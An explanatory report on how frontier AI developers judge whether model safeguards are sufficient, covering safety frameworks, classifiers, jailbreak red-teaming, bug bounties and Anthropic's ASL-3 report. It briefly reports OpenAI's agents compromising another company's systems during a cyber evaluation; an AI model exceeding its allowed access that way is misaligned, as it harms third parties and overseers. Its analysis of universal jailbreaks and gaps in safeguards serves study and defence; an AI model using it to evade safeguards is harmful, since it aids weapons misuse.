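# How frontier AI developers report that their safeguards are sufficient

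## What a safeguard sufficiency determination is

A safeguard sufficiency determination is an AI developer's formal judgement that the protections around a model are good enough given the harm the model could help cause. Companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, make these judgements under safety frameworks they write themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all have one. The frameworks address extreme harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, treats the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, as severe. Safeguards are any measures that make such harms less likely, including training the model to refuse certain requests, screening conversations with software, monitoring, limiting who gets access, and protecting the model itself from theft.

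Before release, a developer has to work out how much harm the model could help someone do without safeguards, and then whether the safeguards reduce that harm enough. It may be acceptable to release a very dangerous model with strong safeguards but not a less dangerous one with weak safeguards. The two questions also need different evidence, because developers measure danger by giving the model exams and tasks, and measure protection by attacking the safeguards.

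The two measurements can interfere with each other, because refusing dangerous questions is a safeguard but also lowers a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives an example. Astra, the company's flagship model, took 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge that someone trying to make a biological weapon would lack. It scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully. Counting those answers as correct raises the score to 90.00%. The model's real ability lies somewhere between the two figures, and OpenAI uses the higher one. Developers can avoid the problem by testing a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse, as OpenAI did in Astra's tests of the most advanced biological abilities.

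### The safeguards and the attacks on them

The parts fit together roughly like the precautions at a pharmacy that stocks morphine. The pharmacist has learned to refuse suspicious prescriptions, and a colleague at the till checks every prescription that comes in and every bag that goes out. Someone checks the week's sales for odd patterns, and the morphine is kept in a locked cabinet.

In an AI product, refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, as the pharmacist does. A classifier, like the colleague at the till, is a separate model that checks users' messages, the main model's answers, or its internal signals, and flags or blocks harmful exchanges. Monitoring corresponds to the review of the week's sales. Security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, corresponds to the cabinet. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model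 without the other protections. Some developers also offer trusted access, a less restricted version for vetted users, much as a hospital can order quantities that a walk-in customer cannot.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its refusals or classifiers. Most jailbreaks get one user an answer to one question, but a universal jailbreak works for most questions in a domain. In red-teaming, testers try to jailbreak the model to find out which attacks work. The testers are often models themselves. A helpful-only model complies with any request. No developer would release one, but testing it shows how much harm the model could do without safeguards.

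Developers rarely rely on one of these defences alone. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says developers usually combine several mitigations in complementary layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that if one layer fails, the others may still prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. If the pharmacist and the colleague each stop nine forgeries in ten, and they make their mistakes independently, one in a hundred gets past both. But a forgery good enough to fool one of them may well fool the other, so more could get through.

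A test of one layer cannot show whether the safeguards as a whole are sufficient. OpenAI states in Astra's system card that it ran its jailbreak tests on the bare model, without the classifiers used in the released product, and that the tests therefore cover only one layer. A high refusal rate in these tests is evidence about the model but not about the other layers. The full system should be harder to break than the bare model, but the bare model's score does not show by how much.

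### From capability finding to verdict

Frameworks that use capability thresholds follow much the same order of steps. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework is a convenient example.

OpenAI first runs automated tests of dangerous abilities, each with a warning level it has fixed in advance. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can conclude whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study with human participants. In biology, for example, a model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help a person with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat.

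Such findings are often less definite than they sound. OpenAI treats any one round of tests as a lower bound on a model's ability, since better prompting or tools might draw out more later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. A finding that a model needs stronger safeguards may therefore mean only that the developer could not rule the danger out. When Anthropic first applied its stronger protections, to Claude Opus 4, it had not determined whether the model required them.

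The capability finding sets the standard that the safeguards must meet. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and during development as well for one at the Critical level.

The next step is the threat model, a description of who might cause harm, how, and with what resources. OpenAI lists the plausible ways the harm could occur under the proposed release, picks safeguards for each, and decides how to measure each safeguard and what result would count as effective. It treats malicious users separately from misaligned models, which cause harm through their own unauthorized actions.

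The threat model also determines what the safeguards may let through, so much of the eventual verdict depends on it. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic aimed its new protections at extended help with the whole process of making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It stated that it was not trying to stop non-universal jailbreaks or hide single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula of sarin. A tester who extracts the formula has therefore not shown that the safeguards fail by Anthropic's standard. Someone who believes that isolated facts or narrow jailbreaks matter disagrees with the threat model, and more red-teaming against that model would not resolve the disagreement.

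Testing follows, and the results go into a Safeguards Report. OpenAI's framework lists four contents for it:

- the routes to severe harm, each matched to the safeguards and security controls that address it
- details of how well those safeguards work
- an assessment of the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place
- notable limitations of the information

A new model does not always require a new report. OpenAI expects most releases to reuse safeguards it has already tested, and its framework covers only releases that could plausibly cross a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. One favourable assessment can therefore support several later products. This avoids duplicate work, but it also makes it important to judge correctly whether an old report still applies to a new model.

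The Safety Advisory Group then weighs the capability finding, the threat model, the evidence on safeguards, and the baseline risk from comparable models that other companies have released. What counts as sufficient therefore depends partly on what a determined person could get elsewhere. The group can recommend release, request more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or narrower conditions of release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the recommendation, and a board committee has oversight. Under the framework, outside groups test the safeguards when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available, but nobody outside the company has to agree that the safeguards are sufficient.

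OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but does not attach a probability to that standard. The newsletter AI Lab Watch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance and so commit OpenAI to little. That seems right about the overall standard but less fair to the individual safeguards, because OpenAI does commit to setting an effectiveness threshold for each one. However, it chooses those thresholds release by release, so readers of the framework cannot know in advance how demanding they will be.

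The determination is also provisional. OpenAI commits to reassessing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. Under a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. A new use of the model or a serious incident could be enough to prompt a reassessment. The public normally receives a summary of the determination.

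### Where the verdict appears

Most outsiders, including customers, journalists, researchers and rival companies, learn the verdict from a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. The verdict may take up a section of the card or a single sentence, and developers sometimes publish it elsewhere first. OpenAI published its verdict on Astra two days before the card, in *Path to Astra* (2026), writing that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI has committed to publishing information about the safeguards on any model beyond the High threshold, but it reserves the right to redact or summarize that information, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety.

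A developer may also publish a safeguards report alongside the card, with room for the threat model and the evidence. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4, partly because it hoped the report would help other developers attempting similar protections.

The decision is based on the internal report. At OpenAI, this report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which then makes a recommendation to the leadership. The group may ask independent experts for their opinion on the evidence, and employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendations, within limits for highly sensitive information. The public never sees the full report. The names can be confusing, because OpenAI calls its internal document a "Safeguards Report", while Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 was published.

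Developers have good reasons to withhold some material. For example, a precise account of which attacks nearly worked would help future attackers. But this means that readers of a system card see the conclusion with only some of the evidence, selected by the company that reached the conclusion.

### How the practice developed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, committing not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. The October 2024 revision split the work into a capability assessment and a safeguards assessment, each with its own report. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) traces the company's method of documenting these assessments to safety cases, the structured arguments that other high-risk industries use to show that a system is safe enough to operate.

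OpenAI adopted the same pair of reports in April 2025 and credited Anthropic's policy in a footnote. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI had until then concentrated on capability reports, which it used to call the Preparedness Scorecard. The timing makes sense because, in OpenAI's view that spring, even its most advanced models without safeguards were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. While that was true, the quality of the safeguards hardly mattered to the decision. The first public safeguards report followed in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

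Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) reorganized the policy around Risk Reports, periodic assessments with their own rules for publication, redaction and external review.

Astra, the model OpenAI ruled on in September 2026, was at the company's highest level of cyber capability. OpenAI's 2025 framework had not worked out safeguards for that level and required the company to halt further development until it had specified some. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework as Astra neared the threshold. The breach occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI first released Astra to a limited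 set of organizations and restricted its most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

Since then OpenAI has argued for making the same kind of judgement earlier. Late that September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but conceded that a safety case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power was still an aspiration. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company has since proposed that developers agree on common standards and show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each successive capability threshold.

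## The standards that safeguards are judged against

Each developer currently judges its safeguards against a standard it wrote itself. Most of these standards are qualitative. They describe what an attacker should be unable to do, or how far the developer should reduce the risk, without setting a maximum probability of harm.

### Anthropic's seven criteria

Anthropic wrote its ASL-3 Deployment Standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduces the text in full. The company has to evaluate whether its measures make it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", and it must satisfy seven criteria to show this:

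1. Threat modeling: make a compelling case that it has sufficiently mapped the threats and the ways an attacker could misuse the system catastrophically, and commit to revising that map.
2. Defense in depth: build a series of layers, each designed to catch attempts that got past the earlier ones.
3. Red-teaming: demonstrate that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to be able to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm, compared with other available tools.
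4. Rapid remediation: show that it will find and fix jailbreaks and other compromises quickly enough that the system does not meaningfully add to an attacker's ability to cause such harm.
5. Monitoring: specify in advance what evidence would show that the system is within the accepted range of risk, and define a process for checking it regularly.
6. Trusted users: set criteria for giving anyone a version with reduced safeguards, and demonstrate that other controls, such as vetting and logging, give equivalent assurance.
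7. Third-party environments: document how the model will meet the other criteria when it runs on a partner's systems.

The red-teaming and remediation criteria require a result. Several of the others mainly require Anthropic to do something, such as build layers of safeguards or write a document, which a company could do badly and still meet the criterion. How strict the standard is therefore depends largely on the red-teaming criterion, which has many qualifiers. People could reasonably disagree about whether an attacker who gets a useful answer once in fifty attempts has done so "consistently", or whether the answer "greatly" increased the attacker's ability.

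In a footnote, Anthropic says it deliberately left the hours of red-teaming, the testers' level of access and the pass mark out of the criterion. It explains that a principled pass mark depends on other things, including how good its monitoring is and how fast it can respond to jailbreaks. It also concedes that the criterion may be difficult or impossible to meet if the developer releases the model's weights, because users could probably remove the safeguards by training the model further. The standard therefore comes close to ruling out an open release of a model this dangerous.

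### What version 3 changed

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that February and explained why the old structure had stopped working. Earlier versions relied on if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards if a model passed a capability threshold. Anthropic considers this a partial success because it pushed the company to develop better classifiers. But the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

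The other problem was with the levels above ASL-3, which Anthropic had left largely undefined. It concluded that a single company might be unable to implement some of the necessary safeguards. It could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to comply with, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

Version 3 instead separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic sets out its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal is to develop a red-teaming method that surpasses the combined contributions of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. The goals are public but not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress.

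Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report explains how capabilities, threat models and safeguards fit together, assesses the overall risk, and addresses any gaps between Anthropic's protections and its recommendations for the industry. In certain circumstances, outside experts must publicly review the report, using a version with few or no redactions. Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require such a review.

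The seven criteria were used to judge whether a model's safeguards were robust enough, while a Risk Report assesses how much risk there is overall. That is closer to what the public wants to know, and it reveals shortfalls that a simple pass would hide. However, it also makes it harder to identify a specific requirement that Anthropic has failed to meet.

### The claims OpenAI accepts

OpenAI's Safeguards Report has to show how the safeguards address each route to severe harm. For harm by malicious users, OpenAI's framework lists three claims that can support a finding that the safeguards are sufficient, and gives examples of evidence for each.

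| Claim | What OpenAI would have to establish | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Malicious users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model | How often red-teamers succeed with given resources; how common jailbreaks were in past releases; results from bounties and benchmarks |
| Usage monitoring | If the model does help, OpenAI stops or catches the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | How many harmful exchanges the monitors catch and how many of their alarms are false; how fast staff respond; how long a new jailbreak takes to patch |
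| Trust-based access | The people who get access will not use it to cause severe harm | Gradual release to wider groups, with careful monitoring for abuse |

OpenAI must address every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of these three claims. A model that is fairly easy to jailbreak could therefore meet the standard if OpenAI catches attackers in time, and a model with few restrictions could meet it if only trustworthy people can use it. This flexibility is sensible because the aim is to prevent harm rather than to pass a particular test. But the standard covers only routes that OpenAI knows about, and the suggested evidence for trust-based access is thin. Monitoring a gradual release detects abuse only after it has started.

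The framework separately lists claims about misaligned models, for example that the model reliably follows instructions or that human and AI overseers would stop it from causing harm.

The April 2025 version also dropped OpenAI's earlier method of testing safeguards, which was to rerun the capability tests on a model with the safeguards added. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses the test questions scores low even if a simple jailbreak would restore all of its abilities, so a low score is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

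On paper, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release only if it is "confident" that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group's participation, although the board can reverse that decision.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets a second test. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of the remaining harm and will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, allowing for appropriate safety margins. This framework covers models that materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries. Neither document states what probability of such an event would be acceptable.

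The two frameworks also cover different subjects. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, arguing that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society can best address many aspects of persuasion but did not think this excused OpenAI. The governance framework covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and relies mainly on monitoring after release.

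### When a rival releases without safeguards

OpenAI's framework contains a marginal-risk clause, which allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards only if it

- assesses that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
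- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate that claim

The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards prevent less harm when attackers can use another model. If someone can get detailed help with a weapon from a freely available system, refusing the same help mostly inconveniences legitimate users. The argument against it is that the least careful developer sets the minimum for every developer with such a clause. OpenAI would have to stay above that minimum, but the clause does not define a margin. It also leaves OpenAI to assess whether the overall risk has increased, which is difficult when several companies' models contribute to it.

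Other companies' models can affect the verdict even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause that lets it adjust the level of safeguards, because its advisory group considers the baseline risk in every determination. OpenAI has to make the public acknowledgement only when it makes an adjustment under the clause. Anthropic's red-teaming criterion also compares a model with "other available tools", so the same safeguards could become easier to justify as other companies' models improve. OpenAI's capability threshold for biology instead compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so improvements in rivals' models do not make a model count as less dangerous.

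### The missing standard for Critical models

OpenAI's High threshold covers models that significantly increase existing risks, and its Critical threshold covers models that could create new kinds of threat with no ready precedent. The 2025 framework had no safeguard standard for Critical models in any category, and it required a halt in every category until one was set. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold.

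The update was still unfinished when Astra neared the threshold. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that by August 18, 2026, the company had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error). It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether this met the requirement to halt depends partly on when the requirement began to apply, since OpenAI did not formally designate Astra as Critical until September 1.

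OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient and described what the company required of them. They must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing attacks that exploit unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. They must also "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. The post covers only cybersecurity, so it does not supply the missing standards for biology or AI self-improvement. As of early October 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework.

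### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three developers' 2025 frameworks contain comparable tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a safety case when a model reaches one of its critical capability levels, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release. This resembles OpenAI's approach in that a committee decides by judging the evidence.

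Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* sorts models by how much they would help someone carry out a catastrophic scenario. Meta will not release a model in the High category until safeguards bring the risk down to Moderate, and it stops development of a model in the Critical category. The standard for safeguards is thus a risk category, and applying it still requires judgement about how much help is too much.

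xAI's *Risk Management Framework* is unusual in setting a number. To deploy a system, xAI requires it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. A model can clearly fail this test, which is a real advantage. But the result depends heavily on the questions and on how hard the testers try to get around the refusals. A system that refuses 96 of 100 blunt requests passes, even if someone with a good jailbreak could get answers to all 100.

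### The dispute over vague standards

AI Lab Watch called OpenAI's High standard "super vague" and argued that it "doesn't really say anything", because its requirement to sufficiently minimize the risk would be right at any level of danger. If a standard doesn't define what counts as failure, a company under commercial pressure can describe almost any result as sufficient.

OpenAI, however, presented the 2025 revision as setting "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimize a risk in practice. The three claims and the examples of evidence do make this standard more specific about what OpenAI's staff should argue and measure, but not about how good the measurements have to be. The framework calls the examples illustrative and says that many of the techniques need further research, which is a fair reason not to turn them into a fixed checklist.

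Anthropic's reason for leaving out a pass mark is more specific. The protection implied by a red-teaming result depends on how quickly the developer notices and fixes jailbreaks. I think this is partly right. Suppose red-teamers need 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak. If the developer would fix it within a day, an attacker may not have time to finish a long weapons project, but if the fix takes two months, the same 100 hours offers much less protection. A developer could still set a target for the whole system, such as the longest time that a working universal jailbreak may remain usable.

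Setting thresholds before testing would also help, because a developer could not then adjust the standard to fit the result. OpenAI's framework requires the company to set a threshold for each safeguard when it selects that safeguard, and Anthropic's monitoring criterion requires the company to specify evidence in advance. Neither requires the developer to publish thresholds before testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for instance, reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for an earlier model, but gives no required minimum. Readers can see that the refusal rate improved, but they cannot tell whether 85% would also have been sufficient.

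The publication rules only partly make up for this. OpenAI must publish its reasoning for a release and information about the safeguards, but it may summarize or redact both. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover more, including the overall level of risk, but may also contain redactions.

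## Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards report and its successors

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the redacted public report on Claude Opus 4, argues that the company's safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic's later Risk Reports reuse much of the argument, so the weaknesses of the 2025 version still matter.

### How Anthropic read its own standard

The standard requires robustness to persistent attempts at misuse, and Anthropic acknowledged that people could reasonably interpret this in several ways. Anthropic took it to mean that it had to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help someone obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and put "significant obstacles" in those paths.

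Anthropic did not set a numerical target, arguing that nobody has yet shown empirically that AI helps individuals build such weapons, so there are no solid statistics for calculating the risk. It counted only the harm that advanced AI adds to what attackers could do with 2023 tools. Under this reading, better models from rivals therefore do not make Anthropic's safeguards look stronger.

Anthropic also considered two stricter readings, under which it would have to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, or make its safeguards 100% effective. It rejected both as disproportionate. Its policy requires it to find and fix jailbreaks quickly, which would make little sense if it expected no jailbreaks. This is a good argument against requiring perfect safeguards but a weaker one for setting aside unlikely paths, because an unlikely path to a very large number of deaths may still account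 for much of the risk.

The word "significant" is also open to interpretation. When Anthropic wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak for most AI models, and the company aimed to end that. A developer could do so and still leave a risk that many people would consider too high.

### The attacker Anthropic had in mind

Anthropic assumed that the attacker has a basic scientific education and needs a lot of help. In this scenario, making a weapon would take weeks to months, and a non-expert would have to ask dozens of questions as things went wrong. Anthropic developed the scenario with the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, and through an expert workshop organized by the Frontier Model Forum.

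This assumption is why Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks. An attacker who needs months of advice needs a jailbreak that keeps working for that long and leaves the model's answers detailed and correct. Anthropic calls this a "highly effective universal jailbreak".

An attacker might instead get a good plan out of the model in one session and then carry it out alone. Anthropic wrote that it could not confidently say how likely this is. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis, reasoning that someone with months to spend would benefit more from ongoing advice. It believes its safeguards also help against short interactions, but is less sure of this.

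### The safeguards

The main safeguard is a set of real-time classifiers that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into three categories (prohibited, permissible but relevant to the threat, and clearly permissible) and then generated synthetic examples of each.

The other measures mostly serve to find and repair classifier failures. Slower offline monitors look for jailbreaks that the classifiers missed. Outside contractors search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login credentials. A bug bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic calculated that the top payment came to $520 an hour for a skilled tester who needed 50 hours. In many cases, Anthropic could adjust the classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but it expected a jailbreak that exposed a fundamental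 weakness to take weeks or months to fix. It exempted some vetted users from the classifiers.

### The evidence and its limits

The largest test was a public challenge in which red-teamers had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. After answering seven questions, they needed at least three more hours to answer the last one.

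An automated grader gave the participants feedback on how well they were doing, and they needed at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question. This made the test easier in one respect than a real attack, because a real attacker would have no such grader and might not know whether an answer was correct. But 50 hours is not much for someone who plans to spend months on a weapon. The result is reassuring mainly because few attackers have the skill, and because a fix may force them to start again.

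The successful jailbreaks also produced worse answers than a helpful-only model. Anthropic scored answers by counting specific details, such as temperatures and purification steps. Across the eight questions, the jailbroken answers' total score was about 69% of the helpful-only model's. The jailbroken answers scored slightly better on one question (4.8 against 4.4), so Anthropic's description of the helpful-only scores as "consistently much higher" is not quite right. Anthropic also cautioned that participants moved on once they had a passing answer, so they may not have extracted everything they could.

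The main weakness of the challenge is that it tested earlier classifiers than the ones Anthropic deployed. The deployed classifiers were smaller and had a lower target for false alarms, and Anthropic conceded that they might be less robust. Anthropic may have made the change partly to reduce computation. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation increased compute use by 23.7%. In addition, the challenge was about chemical weapons, but the deployed classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, as Anthropic disclosed in a footnote to the companion report.

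Anthropic used automated tests to bridge the gap between the old classifiers and the new ones.

| Test of the release-candidate classifiers | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 prompts, made by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks saved from an earlier bug bounty | 98.3% (earlier classifiers: 93.1%) |
| Questions from Anthropic's own trial of planning a biological attack | 100% |
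| Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert questions | 72.3% |
| WMDP, a public set of questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge | 64.6% |

The two lowest figures come from question sets that exclude the most hazardous material, and Anthropic did not intend to block everything in them, so the low figures do not indicate failures. The 99.7% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because all 10,000 prompts came from 25 questions and from techniques that Anthropic already knew. The test shows that the new classifiers resist known attacks and suggests that they are at least as good as their predecessors, but it does not measure how long a skilled person would need to invent a new attack.

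Anthropic tested its repairs by taking about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming and splitting them by date. It had language models write variations on the older attacks, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on the newer ones. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. However, the false-alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Retraining took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another one to two hours, though deployment could add days. Testing on later attacks was sensible, but all the attacks came from the same body of red-teaming, and the repairs might work less well against a truly new method.

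Anthropic's most direct evidence on harm was a trial with 24 people who had scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus, and biosecurity specialists graded the plans. One group had only the internet, another had a helpful-only model, and the third had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did not do statistically significantly better than the internet group, even though technical problems led to it having an extra day. The helpful-only group did significantly better than both.

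The trial is useful because it measures what an attacker would gain rather than how often a classifier blocks something. But it had only eight people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also covered only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that the result holds for others.

### One day in five to ten

In its boldest claim, Anthropic estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on "1 day out of 5–10, or less". It gave this estimate as a judgement, without a calculation.

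The proportion depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how long they last. If each one works for five days before Anthropic fixes it, a proportion of one day in ten implies a new public jailbreak every 50 days, and one day in five implies one every 25 days. If fixes take twice as long, jailbreaks must appear half as often for the estimate to hold.

If a weapons project takes 60 days, the attacker would have a working public jailbreak on 6 to 12 of them. That is a serious obstacle if those days are scattered and the attacker needs steady advice, because an experiment might fail on day 20 and the next chance to ask about it might not come until day 28. The obstacle is the waiting, since someone could ask dozens of questions in a single day.

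If the attacker needs help only briefly, the estimate implies very little protection. If each day has an independent one-in-ten chance of being open, an attacker willing to wait two weeks has about a 77% chance of finding at least one open day. At one in five, the chance is 96%. The safeguards would no longer keep a patient attacker out, though they would still make the answers worse and might help Anthropic notice the attacker.

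Open days are also likely to be consecutive, because a jailbreak normally keeps working until someone fixes it. One day in ten is about 36 days a year. If a single hard-to-fix jailbreak accounted for all of them, an attacker could have help for more than half of a 60-day project. At one day in five, the 73 open days could cover the whole project. This is a realistic case, because Anthropic expects some repairs to take weeks or months. The length of the longest open period would therefore be a better measure of protection than the average. Anthropic did add that it would very likely notice if jailbreaks became far more available than expected, and that it could then take more costly measures.

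### The other routes to help

A public jailbreak is only one of seven "threat variants" in the report. Anthropic considered the other six unlikely:

- An attacker finds a private universal jailbreak. They would have to find it well before the bounty hunters and everyone else looking for one.
- An attacker gets a private jailbreak from someone else, perhaps on a black market. The seller would have to keep it from Anthropic and forgo the bounty, and the buyer would risk detection.
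- An attacker obtains or exploits an exemption for trusted users, for example by stealing a customer's access key. Anthropic relied on vetting and monitoring to prevent this.
- An attacker steals the model's weights. Anthropic thought this would be very challenging for the vast majority of attackers.
- Someone else steals the weights and makes an unprotected model widely available. They would have to do so without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down.
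- An attacker learns enough by asking about apparently harmless topics. Anthropic designed the classifiers to block this.

These are mostly arguments rather than measurements. The argument about black markets is plausible because it requires several things to happen together. The argument about harmless topics is much weaker, because it is essentially that the classifiers should work because Anthropic designed them to.

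### When Anthropic would reconsider

Anthropic promised to reassess the argument at least once a year, and also before it released a significantly different model, put a model into a new product or offered a new form of access such as fine-tuning. Between assessments, it would watch for

- changes in the threat model, such as evidence that attackers need less time with the model
- lasting changes in its safeguards, or differences between products
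- strong universal jailbreaks in public
- leaked credentials, particularly from exempt organizations
- dangerous topics that the classifiers do not cover
- signs that jailbreaks are worth more than the bounty pays.

If a change could materially weaken the argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The deadline is useful, but most of the triggers are not quantified. Anthropic cited this part of the report as meeting the requirement to specify in advance what evidence would show acceptable risk. A reader could use the estimate of one day in 5 to 10 as a test, but Anthropic did not commit to treating a higher figure as a failure. It described its possible responses as examples rather than commitments.

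### What Anthropic withheld

The public report summarizes the threat models, but the details are internal. Anthropic explained in the companion report that publishing them might encourage attempts at misuse. It also withheld some proprietary information and unfinished analyses and, citing confidentiality, its documentation of how the safeguards work on partners' systems.

The companion report adds a little about partners' systems, stating that the classifiers are consistent across environments while monitoring and repairs have "some technical implementation differences". The omission of the threat models matters more. Nearly every result in the safeguards report is reassuring only if the attacker needs sustained help, and outsiders cannot examine the detailed case for that assumption.

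### The February 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers the company's activities as a whole and includes the material previously covered in the safeguards report. System cards still report each model's capabilities. By February, the protections from 2025 also applied to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

Anthropic restated much of the earlier text, often in the same words. It still assumed an attacker who needs weeks or months of help, prioritized universal jailbreaks and kept most of the threat variants. But it narrowed its focus to chemical and biological weapons, because radiological and nuclear weapons depend more on access to materials than on knowledge.

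The most valuable addition is a check of the earlier estimate. Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak since May 2025, so the record was better than the estimated one day in 5 to 10. It had learned of private jailbreaks through its bounty and outside testers and had fixed all but the most recent, though the fixes took longer than it had hoped. The fast retraining in the 2025 experiment was evidently only part of what a real fix requires.

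The contractors who search private forums had found no universal jailbreaks there either, but Anthropic admitted that they may have failed to get into the right forums. The absence of public jailbreaks is better evidence, because Anthropic defines a public jailbreak as one that an ordinary internet search would find.

To avoid testing one classifier and deploying another, Anthropic also now generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before deploying a significantly changed system. The top payment had risen to $45,000, and more than 100 people took part in an average month. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a separate paper by Anthropic researchers, describes over 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's.

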